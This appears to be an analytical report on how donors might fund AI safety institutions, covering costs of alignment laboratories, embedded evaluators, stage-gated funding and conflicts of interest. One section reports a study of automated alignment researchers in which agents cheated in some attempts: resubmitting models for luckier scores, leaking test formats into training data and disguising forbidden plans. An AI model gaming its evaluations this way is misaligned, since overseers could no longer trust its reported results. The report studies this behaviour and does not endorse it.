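Meta's own experience is discouraging. The contributor thinks Meta paid enormous sums but attracted little top talent, because the best people already have plenty of money and many are loyal to their employers. They may find safety work more appealing than working for Meta, or less interesting than building more capable models. Very high pay could also cause resentment among existing staff or move managers from one safety group to another. Bonuses for recruits from outside the field would at least avoid taking staff from other safety groups.

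### AI agents as researchers

If AI agents could do most of the research, a laboratory would need fewer people and therefore fewer managers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested one version of this idea by having agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information.

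For each behaviour, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

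The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.85 would have closed 0.45 of the 0.6 gap, or 75%. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the test scores, so a method that brought no improvement on just one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

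The agents found methods that worked for all ten behaviours. The leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the ones chosen for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for proposals from six human researchers (Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*).

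Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. At $4 an hour for each of five agents, the models cost about $130, excluding chips and monitoring. A researcher who used the full eight hours allowed cost $1,200.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good that attempt was. A fairer comparison would give people the same chips, time to revise and perhaps their own agents.

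Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from a human idea and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. For this kind of work, the agents did not seem to need an experienced researcher to tell them which method to try.

But people had already made the hardest decisions. They had chosen the ten behaviours, checked that the tests measured them, set the rules and decided what counted as damage to a model. The scores could then sort 1,601 methods automatically, and a person needed to read only the best few. When a research question has no trustworthy test, as with whether a model has a hidden aim nobody has thought of, someone must judge the attempts one by one. At an hour each, reading 1,601 of them would take a researcher most of a year.

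The monitors also confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Others copied a test's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these cases produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a winner. However, the monitor that confirmed the cases was the same model as the agents, and it may have missed some. Chen and colleagues also warn that a more determined agent could manipulate the tests themselves.

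The study did not test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and each experiment on them would take far longer than 30 minutes. The study shows that agents can already do research well when experiments are quick and results are measurable, but it provides little evidence of how well they handle the disputed questions for which AI safety most needs senior people.

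Employers expect AI agents to make judgement more valuable. MATS's interviewees said senior engineers get much more from AI tools than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code. The interviewees expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior people to run experiments and more people who can choose research directions and check the results. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) likewise predicts that organizations will rely more on experienced managers as people delegate more work to AI.

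Both effects could be real. If agents let 50 people do the work of 300, a laboratory would need about 12 managers instead of 62. But each of the 50 would be supervising agents, so nearly all of them would need good research judgement. The laboratory could no longer give its simplest work to beginners, so it would lose the junior jobs in which people now acquire that judgement. A donor planning for 2030 should probably fund fewer posts than it would without agents, and keep some for trainees even when an agent would be cheaper.

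### Whether good institutions attract the people

The shortage of managers may partly reflect the jobs AI safety has offered so far. A manager who runs a 60-person division at a technology company has little reason to join a 12-person non-profit with two years of funding, but might consider a well-funded laboratory with a respected director and plenty of computing power. Surveys of small organizations would not detect this interest.

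Marblestone and Gamick support this view, concluding that "attracting talent is not an obstacle" for FROs despite competition from technology companies. AISI is better evidence because it competes for the same people as a safety laboratory would. It had more than 100 technical staff within three years of its launch. With six reports per manager, that implies about 20 managers, though some staff may not stay long. MATS also found that a few larger organizations could have taken on more people but had internal limits on headcount.

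FROs are small, however, and AISI could offer government authority and early access to models. A private laboratory with 300 researchers would need three times as many managers and might have neither. The FTX Future Fund's experience also suggests that money alone does not attract founders from outside, although the fund offered grants rather than jobs at an established laboratory.

Before renting a building, a donor could test the idea by naming a director and guaranteeing five years of funding if enough people agreed to join. The director could then make conditional offers to 20 senior managers, at least half from outside AI safety. If only three accepted, the donor would know that 300 researchers was too many to plan for.

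## Whether philanthropy could pay for a frontier-scale alignment laboratory

A laboratory close in scale to the leading AI companies would need chips as well as managers, and the chips could cost far more. People who want such a laboratory for alignment may have any of three institutions in mind:

- An open-weight laboratory would download models that other organizations have released and study them.
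- A training laboratory would build its own models, close to the most capable in existence, and so control every step of their training.
- An embedded laboratory would place its staff inside the leading AI companies, or under contract with them, to study the companies' own models.

Donors could afford an open-weight laboratory or an embedded one, each of which would cost roughly $100 million a year. A training laboratory would cost between $1.3 billion and $6.3 billion in its first year and probably much more in later years, so donors could not keep it near the frontier for long.

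### The price of a training run

The cost of training a model depends on how many calculations it takes, how many a chip can do in an hour and what the chip costs to rent. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best. If a training run achieves 40% of that, each chip does

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ calculations an hour.

The 40% and the table's rent of $3 an hour are both assumptions. The calculation counts come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. It calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

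| Model | Released | Calculations | Chip-hours | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 million | $12 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 46 million | $138 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 347 million | $1.04 billion |

Besides the final run, developers pay for many earlier experiments and some failed runs. The budgets below allow four times the cost of the final run for these, which is another guess.

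### Three yearly budgets

The Counterfactual's figure for senior researchers at AI companies was $500,000 to $1 million a year. The open-weight and embedded budgets use an average of $500,000 per person across senior, junior and support staff, including office costs. The training laboratory's budget uses $1 million per person because the laboratory would compete directly for the people who build the most capable models. Companies rarely publish what they spend on security, so the security figures are guesses.

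| | Open-weight | Training | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 × $500,000 = $50 million | 500 × $1 million = $500 million | 150 × $500,000 = $75 million |
| Computing | 2,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $3 = $53 million | 5 × the final run = $0.69 billion (GPT-5) to $5.2 billion (Grok 4) | 500 chips × 8,760 hours × $3 = $13 million |
| Security | $5 million | 10% of the above = $0.12 billion to $0.57 billion | $10 million |
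| Total | $108 million | $1.3 billion to $6.3 billion | $98 million |

The embedded laboratory would have 20 people at each of five companies and another 50 outside them to analyse results, negotiate access and publish. The companies would supply most of the computing power.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. By its estimate, at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, or $11.9 billion a year at the same rate. The next table compares the budgets with that sum and with what AI safety would receive if it got a tenth of the new giving.

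| Laboratory | Share of $440 million (1.2% payout) | Share of $2.1 billion (separate rates for each pool) | Share of $3.7 billion (10% payout) | Share of Anthropic's research computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 25% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Training, GPT-5 scale | 297% | 62% | 35% | 11% |
| Training, Grok 4 scale | 1,427% | 299% | 170% | 53% |
| Embedded | 22% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

Even a donor with enough money might have to wait for the chips. A run the size of Grok 4's would use about 120,000 of them for four months. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and pays more per unit when it needs it at short notice. A training laboratory that placed its order in mid-2027 might not be able to start a large run until the second half of 2028.

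### What a four-month delay would hide

The open-weight laboratory would always study models somewhat weaker than the best. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI comparison had found a gap of three months and 7 points, so open-weight models do not seem to be catching up.

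The delay is longer for some dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026. Private tests, which developers can't prepare for, have also tended to show a longer delay than public ones.

For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. At the average delay, outside researchers could expect to download equally capable models around November 2026, and models as good at hacking around January or February 2027. If the agents ran on an unreleased model, the wait would be longer. An open-weight laboratory therefore could not warn anyone about a new closed model before its release.

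A delay of a few months matters much less for a two-year project on detecting hidden aims. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers current models extremely informative. If he is right, open-weight models that reach the same level a few months later should be informative too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could already do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable.

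Even after a company publishes a model's weights, it usually keeps the training data and methods private, so the laboratory's researchers could find a hidden aim in the model without being able to tell how it got there. The laboratory would also depend on companies continuing to publish weights. Many of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and if these companies stopped releasing weights, the delay would grow every month.

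### What donors would get by training a model

Training a model might not shorten the delay. The smaller training budget pays for a run the size of GPT-5's, and GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch's index. In April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scores 151.6. A donor could therefore spend $1.3 billion to train a model about as capable as one that anyone can already download.

That budget may be too high, because newer developers often need much less computing. Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher than Grok 4 and was trained with roughly an eightieth of the computation, if Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is about right. The Chinese company DeepSeek claimed that training the model that made it famous cost only about $6 million. But a training laboratory that copied these methods would probably end up with another model like Kimi, and the open-weight laboratory can already use Kimi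 for free.

The best reason to train a model is to watch unwanted aims develop. Researchers could save copies at every stage, change the training data and see whether the aims still appear. They could do much of this with a smaller model. If total development costs five times as much as the final training run, a model like Kimi K2.5 would cost about $60 million, slightly more than the open-weight laboratory's yearly computing budget. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit separate from Paul Allen's brain institute, already publishes the weights, training data and code for its Olmo models. Experiments on these models would be cheaper still, but some kinds of deception may appear only in more capable ones.

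### OpenAI's years as a non-profit

OpenAI started in 2015 as an institution much like the one some donors now want to build. It received about $137 million in donations in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Elon Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Its mission helped it recruit. Co-founder Greg Brockman offered jobs to ten sought-after researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted.

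The donations averaged $34 million a year, and four years of them would roughly pay for one final training run of GPT-5's size. In 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company, controlled by the non-profit, to raise money from investors. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, which donors could easily have covered. By early 2025 OpenAI had spent over $100 million on training a single model, which donors would have struggled to fund.

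In July 2023, OpenAI also promised a new internal "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received anything close to 20%.

The promise is still worth reviving in a form that outsiders can check. A fifth of Anthropic's current research computing would be worth about $2.4 billion a year, or 22 times the open-weight laboratory's budget. No donor could match that, but a donor could pay people to verify that a company gives its alignment researchers what it promised them.

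The OpenAI Foundation might be able to pay for much of a training laboratory, but a laboratory that relied on its money could hardly claim to be independent of OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that the Foundation has pledged $25 billion to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience", with no published timetable. If half of this went to AI over ten years, that would be $1.25 billion a year, almost enough for the cheaper training budget. In January 2026, however, the Foundation shared all but one of its board members with the company.

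### Non-profits that left the frontier, and LawZero

EleutherAI, a non-profit that began by building an open alternative to GPT-3, has remained a charity with a budget of under $3 million a year. The Chronicle reports that a venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for it if it became a company, and EleutherAI refused. It no longer tries to build the largest open models and now studies how AI systems make decisions and maintains datasets that other researchers use.

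Ai2 made a similar choice with much more money, including $125 million from Allen. It still releases open models but has put more effort into tools that companies have little reason to build, such as one that detects illegal fishing. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to Ai2's open models for science, or about $30 million a year. Both groups do useful work, but neither provides evidence that donations can keep a laboratory at the frontier.

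LawZero is a more recent attempt to build a safer kind of AI with donors' money. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, launched it in Montreal in June 2025. Its first donors included Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer at Skype (Waters, 2025, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true instead of pursuing goals. It could supervise AI agents made by others by estimating the chance that a proposed action was harmful and blocking the action if that chance was above a set threshold.

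Bengio expected LawZero's first $30 million to last 15 staff about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That is $20 million a year, or $1.3 million per person, and LawZero has said it spends most of its money on computing. By August it had raised more than $35 million, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). The Canadian government has since signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, but The Logic gave no amount. LawZero (2026) also announced a gift of computing resources from Nvidia.

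LawZero therefore has backers besides philanthropists, and gifts of computing may be easier to get than cash. But investors provide much larger sums. The AI researcher Yann LeCun's new company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That is nearly 30 times what LawZero had raised in its first few months. If Scientist AI works in small tests and Bengio wants to train a version as capable as the leading agents, he will have to choose whether to take investors' money, as OpenAI did in 2019.

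### A CERN for AI

Some people want governments to pay instead, through an international laboratory modelled on CERN. The phrase "CERN for AI" covers very different plans. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used it in February 2025 to describe a €20 billion fund for large computing centres that European companies and scientists would share. Alignment research could run there, but it is not the centres' main purpose. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a more detailed plan for a laboratory to develop trustworthy AI, which it estimated would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years.

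The think tank's figure comes to €10–12 billion a year, about what Anthropic spends on research computing. This estimate supports the view that a full-scale public laboratory would cost more than the training budget above and that governments would have to provide most of the money. Philanthropists could pay for the design work and the first few staff. They would also need to persuade the governments to agree on a purpose, because an institution that has to both serve European industry and restrain dangerous AI could easily neglect one goal.

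### Embedded outside evaluators

An embedded laboratory would depend more on permission than on money. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared this to the way banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access whether or not other companies did.

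Anthropic let in the first team, six METR employees, in October. They received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

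Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier of evaluators who would get more information and could publish without approval.

Embedded evaluators are by far the cheapest way to get access to frontier models. Six of them cost $3 million a year at $500,000 each, and they let METR learn things that a training laboratory with a billion-dollar budget could not, such as what Anthropic's own staff know about a training run that went wrong.

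In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that the six-person team would spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. He pointed out that banks get much larger teams of examiners. Krell sells security services, but his concern is reasonable for a company with thousands of employees. A team of 20 would cost $10 million a year, which a donor could easily afford if the company agreed to the larger team.

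Evaluators also do a narrower job than alignment researchers. They judge whether a model and the company's precautions are adequate, while an alignment laboratory would try to invent better methods. An interpretability researcher could not do some of that work without knowing the model's architecture. An embedded laboratory would need a broader agreement, including a share of the company's chips and permission to read and change the model's internal values.

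The terms also depend on the companies. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that the companies still choose their own evaluators. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's four conditions for evaluating frontier models are expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence. Philanthropists can help with independence by paying the evaluators, provided that the money does not depend on the company's share price. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a law to include embedded evaluators, which would make their access much harder to withdraw.

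### Adding to the race

A new laboratory might make AI more dangerous by giving the leading companies another competitor. OpenAI began with promises about safety, and former employees founded Anthropic for similar reasons. Both now race to build more capable models. Amodei argues that a careful company can lead rivals to adopt better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

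The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy pushes others to race towards superintelligence too, and that even the best safety practices it could spread this way would be far from adequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's account, a company can influence others from second place. If so, a donor has less reason to pay for a new laboratory at the front.

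A training laboratory could reduce the problem by selling nothing and keeping its models private, so that it took no customers from rivals. But it would still bid for scarce chips and teach several hundred people to build frontier models, whom companies could then hire away. EleutherAI staff have tripled or quadrupled their pay by leaving for companies such as OpenAI and Google.

The objection is much weaker against the other two laboratories, which would not build near-frontier models. Their research could still help companies make more capable models. For example, developers who better understood a model's internal workings might find ways to train it more efficiently. The laboratories could delay publishing such results, but they would have to publish most of their methods to be of much use.

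### Commercial pressure and stolen weights

OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and donors who remember this will worry that a training laboratory would also become a company. The laboratory's charter could forbid it to issue shares and require it to give its assets to another charity if it closed. These rules would stop the founders from selling the laboratory, but it would still need money to train its next model. After a few years, the board might have to choose between changing the rules and falling behind. A budget that donors can sustain is better protection, and a laboratory that does not train large models is easier to fund this way.

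Anthropic tried to protect its purpose without giving up investors. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust of people with no financial stake elects most of the company's board, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to ordinary shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not automate AI research. An unusual legal structure may do little to protect the company's purpose from such competitive pressure.

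Theft mainly threatens the training laboratory. Someone who copied its weights would get a near-frontier model without paying for it, and could remove any safeguards. The laboratory could limit the harm by training only models no more capable than those already available to download, but it would then lose most of its reason to exist. The open-weight laboratory has no secret weights to protect, although it would have to guard any unpublished methods for making models more dangerous. In an embedded laboratory, the weights would stay on the company's computers. Each outside researcher adds a risk of leaks, so the company could let most of them run experiments on the model but not copy it.

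### Keeping up after the first year

A training laboratory that reached the frontier would need far more money to stay there. According to estimates in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's spending on research computing and internal use grew by a factor of 4.9 in a year, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. If the laboratory's $1.3 billion budget had to grow at that rate, it would reach $6.4 billion in the second year and almost $32 billion in the third. The third-year budget would take about 86% of the $37 billion a year in Ransohoff's lower estimate, which covers every cause.

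A donor can't outspend a company like Anthropic. Its growth may have been unusually fast and will probably slow, but it has already agreed to buy much more computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that its largest contracts will average $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver, compared with about $18 billion a year for all its computing now. Anthropic also has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, enough to pay for the larger training budget for 20 years.

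An open-weight laboratory keeps up more cheaply because other organizations pay to train the new models it studies. It would still need more chips as those models grew, and would have to repeat some experiments every few months. If a method for detecting deception worked on one model and failed on the next, the laboratory would at least learn that the method was fragile. An embedded laboratory avoids the delay as long as the companies let it stay.

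### Splitting about $200 million a year

The open-weight and embedded laboratories would work well together, at a combined cost of $206 million a year. Researchers could develop methods on open-weight models, which nobody can take away from them, and embedded staff could then try the best methods on the companies' newest models. If AI safety got a tenth of the giving at the sceptics' payout rate, the two laboratories would use just under half of that money. If it got only a hundredth, or $44 million, donors could still pay for 20 evaluators at each of two companies and spend the remaining $24 million on a smaller open-weight laboratory.

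The two should probably be separate organizations. If one director ran both, a company that disliked a paper about its open-weight models could threaten to expel the embedded staff, and the director would have a strong reason to soften the paper.

Together they would employ 250 people and need about 50 managers for them, so they may take several years to reach full size even if donors offer the whole sum at once.

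## Funding in stages, oversight and closure

Donors can fund a large laboratory in stages, paying several teams a small amount first and then giving most of the money to the ones that do well. A stage gate is a date, agreed in advance, by which a project must show set results or lose further funding. The genome project's sequencing trial ended with a stage gate, and Convergent's FROs use go/no-go points as stage gates.

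### NSF's X-Labs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is about to try funding independent laboratories in stages. The technology news site MeriTalk reported that on 14 May 2026 NSF announced up to $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, a programme it had previewed in December 2025. The terms in the table come from slides that NSF (2026) showed to applicants.

| Phase | Money for each team | Length | Work |
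|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to $1.5 million in all | 9 months | Plan the laboratory and make it independent |
| 1 | $10 million to $50 million a year | 2 to 3 years | Build the technology with full-time leaders |
| 2 | $10 million to $50 million a year | 2 to 3 years | Refine it and find other support |

Zhang (2025), in *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams*, reported that NSF planned to choose two to four teams per topic for the first nine months (Phase 0) and then keep one or two. NSF has since announced five topics. With four teams in each, Phase 0 would cost at most $30 million, or 2% of the budget. The later phases are far more expensive. A team that received the maximum in every phase would get $300 million, so the programme could pay for only five such teams.

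NSF had hoped to select its first teams by mid-2026. It now expects the quantum technology teams to begin Phase 0 in December 2026 and Phase 1 in September 2027. Its X-Labs page listed no teams as of 3 December. None of the five topics is AI safety. The rules also exclude proposals whose main purpose is to build a testbed or data centre, so a laboratory for testing AI models might not qualify even under a suitable topic.

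A safety donor could still copy parts of the design. Under the NSF solicitation, NSF pays a team only after accepting that the team has met a milestone, though the two sides can renegotiate milestones as the technology changes. Each Phase 0 team must also submit small, medium and large budgets for Phase 1. A donor who asked for the same three budgets would learn what a laboratory expected to do with extra money, and could use this to estimate the laboratory's absorptive capacity.

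Phase 0's main weakness is that it mostly produces documents. NSF requires plans for data, intellectual property, security, governance, milestones and budgets, while technical milestones are optional. Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, says in *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026) that NSF does want some technical progress in Phase 0. But at an FRO's average cost, $1.5 million pays for about six people for nine months. NSF may therefore choose the teams that write the best plans. As of July, NSF had not yet written its criteria for Phase 1, according to R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*.

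A funding gate also saves little money if nearly every project passes it. NSF's National Quantum Virtual Laboratory began with 11 pilot projects, according to the National Quantum Initiative's *Final Pilot Projects Announced for NSF National Quantum Virtual Laboratory*. MeriTalk's *NSF Adds 5 Teams to Quantum Virtual Lab Design Competition* (2026) reports that nine teams had won $4 million each for the design stage by June 2026. If all nine came from the pilots, the first gate stopped only two teams.

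### How good a gate has to be

Suppose ten teams want $50 million each, and two of them would succeed if they got it. Funding all ten costs $500 million. A donor could instead give each team $5 million, then choose two and give each another $45 million:

10 × $5 million + 2 × $45 million = $140 million.

| Plan | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund all ten in full | $500 million | 2 | $250 million |
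| Gate picks both of the right teams | $140 million | 2 | $70 million |
| Gate picks one of them | $140 million | 1 | $140 million |
| Gate picks at random | $140 million | 0.4 on average | $350 million |

A gate that doesn't pick out better teams is worse than no gate, because the donor spends $5 million on each of eight teams and learns nothing. But the gate doesn't have to be very good. To match full funding's $250 million per success, it must produce 0.56 successes on average, so each of the two chosen teams needs a 28% chance of success, compared with 20% for a team picked at random.

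But cost per success can mislead a donor who has plenty of money. A gate that misses one of the two good teams saves $360 million and loses a success. If a success is worth more than $360 million and the donor has no other good use for the savings, funding all ten teams would have been better. AI safety could soon have more money than good teams. In that case, the donor could keep four teams after the gate instead of two. That would cost $230 million, or $115 million per success if the four included both good teams.

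### Warren Weaver and molecular biology

The strongest evidence against early gates is the record of Warren Weaver, an applied mathematician who took over the Rockefeller Foundation's Natural Sciences Division in 1932. According to FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, he put about 80% of the division's budget into a single field for roughly two decades. The field had no name until he called it molecular biology in 1938. He thought physicists' tools could transform biology, which still relied mainly on the optical microscope.

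Many of the key experiments in the Rockefeller Foundation's molecular biology programme failed or barely worked in its first five years, so a funding review in 1937 that required working experiments would probably have closed it. In 1948 the physicist Leo Szilard was still wondering whether the field was too young to enter. James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953. By FreakTakes' count, molecular biology had produced 18 Nobel Prizes by 1965, 15 of which went to people the foundation had funded, on average about two decades before the prize.

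FreakTakes calls Weaver the best scientific philanthropist of all time and chose to write about him because he succeeded. Few people write about funders who spent twenty years on a field that produced nothing, so we can't tell from his record how often such patience succeeds. The 15 prizes also partly reflect how much of the field Rockefeller funded, and some of the winners would surely have found money elsewhere.

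Weaver was patient with a field, but he did not promise to support every project in it. He followed the research closely enough to judge which failures were useful and which were dead ends. He spent the other 20% of his budget looking for the next field and was willing to leave molecular biology once other funders could support it. His next big commitment was to crop research, which contributed to the large rise in harvests known as the Green Revolution.

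### Patience, gates and short timelines

A gate is useful if teams that will succeed already look different from teams that will fail. In the Great Refactor they probably would, because if maintainers reject the first ten translated libraries, they will probably reject the next several hundred too. Janelia's fly connectome team, by contrast, spent nearly a decade making its microscope reliable, and in the fifth year an outsider would have had trouble telling the project from a failing one.

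Much basic research on alignment is like the connectome in this respect. A donor could follow Weaver by committing to a question for ten years while changing which groups it supports. It could give each group a rolling five-year grant and decide each year whether to extend it by a year. A group that loses the donor's confidence would still have four years to finish its work or find new money. Stage gates would work better for secure computing facilities, datasets and other engineering projects, because a small version can test the riskiest assumption.

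Short AI timelines make Weaver's approach less attractive. Two decades from 2027 is 2047, long after many people in the field expect AI to have transformed society. But gates also take time. NSF's quantum teams submitted their proposals in July 2026 and cannot get full funding until September 2027, 14 months later. If a safety donor copied this schedule and expected transformative AI within five years, the selection process would use nearly a quarter of that time.

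A private donor can move faster. It could put the next stage's money in a separate account before the first stage begins, keep paying every team during the review, and let each team advance as soon as it meets its milestones. NSF also plans to allow early advancement if it has the funds. A donor who thinks money will be of little use after 2032 has less reason to save $360 million by running a gate, and might fund all ten teams at once and stop only those that are clearly failing.

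### Planning the end

Whichever approach donors choose, they need to plan for how projects will end. FROs do this from the start, which is easier than waiting until there are staff who would lose their jobs.

Donors should set aside money at the start to close an FRO properly. For the average FRO of 20 people, six months' funding at the end would cost up to $3.5 million, and paying two people to maintain its software or data for another five years would cost the same again. Together that is up to a fifth of a $35 million budget. Donors should also get a successor to agree in writing to take over the product, and ask an outside group to install and run it while the original team can still help.

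NSF expects that by the end of Phase 2 a successful X-Lab will either have outside support or have finished its mission and turned into something else. It also allows for a Phase 3 if more funding would serve the national interest. This would let an exceptional laboratory continue, but most directors will probably believe their own laboratory qualifies.

The MIT economist Pierre Azoulay has warned in *Science* that institutes with large block grants can become rigid and give a few leaders too much power over other scientists' careers. He accepts that ordinary grants are slow and bureaucratic, but thinks they give scientists more independence and more places to seek money. The Federation of American Scientists disagrees with him about X-Labs. It calls the programme a worthwhile experiment and estimates that it takes up only about 2% of NSF's research budget. Caleb Watney, whose proposal helped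 inspire X-Labs, told Zhang that it is "not a true experiment unless there's some way for the thing to fail". Azoulay and the Federation could both be right, provided NSF closes the laboratories that disappoint.

Some institutions have good reasons to continue, as the Allen Institute did after finishing its mouse atlas. A safety laboratory's board could apply Janelia's deletion test every five years and ask whether others would do the work if the laboratory closed. The people who answer that question should not work for the laboratory. For example, an evaluation laboratory might no longer be necessary if governments tested every major model and published the results.

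### Donors with shares in AI companies

Stage gates also give donors power over what a laboratory reports. A donor who owns shares in an AI company could end a project after an unfavourable report and claim that it had missed its milestones. The laboratory's staff would know this and might soften the report even if the donor did nothing.

Shares given directly to the laboratory create a similar problem. Suppose the laboratory holds $500 million of Anthropic stock and finds a serious flaw in an Anthropic model. If publishing the finding made the share price fall by 10%, about as much as it fell in the stock's first few days of trading, the laboratory would lose $50 million.

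| Safeguard | Problem it reduces | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sell donated shares immediately | The laboratory loses money if its findings hurt the company | The donor may still own shares |
| Pay for several years in advance | The donor can punish a bad report | The laboratory will eventually want more money |
| Let an independent grantmaker choose the projects | The donor can favour friendly groups | The grantmaker needs the donor too |
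| Set criteria in advance and have outsiders judge them | The donor can misuse a gate | Someone has to choose the outsiders |
| Limit the share of income from any one company's staff and investors | The laboratory depends on a single company | Share prices of different AI companies may fall together |

NSF wants each X-Lab to control its own hiring, spending, research directions and intellectual property, and to have a board that shares no members with a parent institution. R&D World reports that NSF later made this test of independence more flexible. As a further safeguard, a safety donor could apply a strict version and also forbid anyone with shares in an AI company from sitting on the board.

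Existing safety groups have very different policies on money from AI companies and their employees. METR told Transformer in March 2026 that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. FAR.AI and two other well-known groups had published no policy on gifts from the companies' employees.

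Refusing all such gifts would mean giving up much of the available funding if most new money for AI safety comes from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the groups best placed to review it. A reasonable compromise might be to hold evaluators to METR's standard but let groups doing basic research accept the money through an independent fund.

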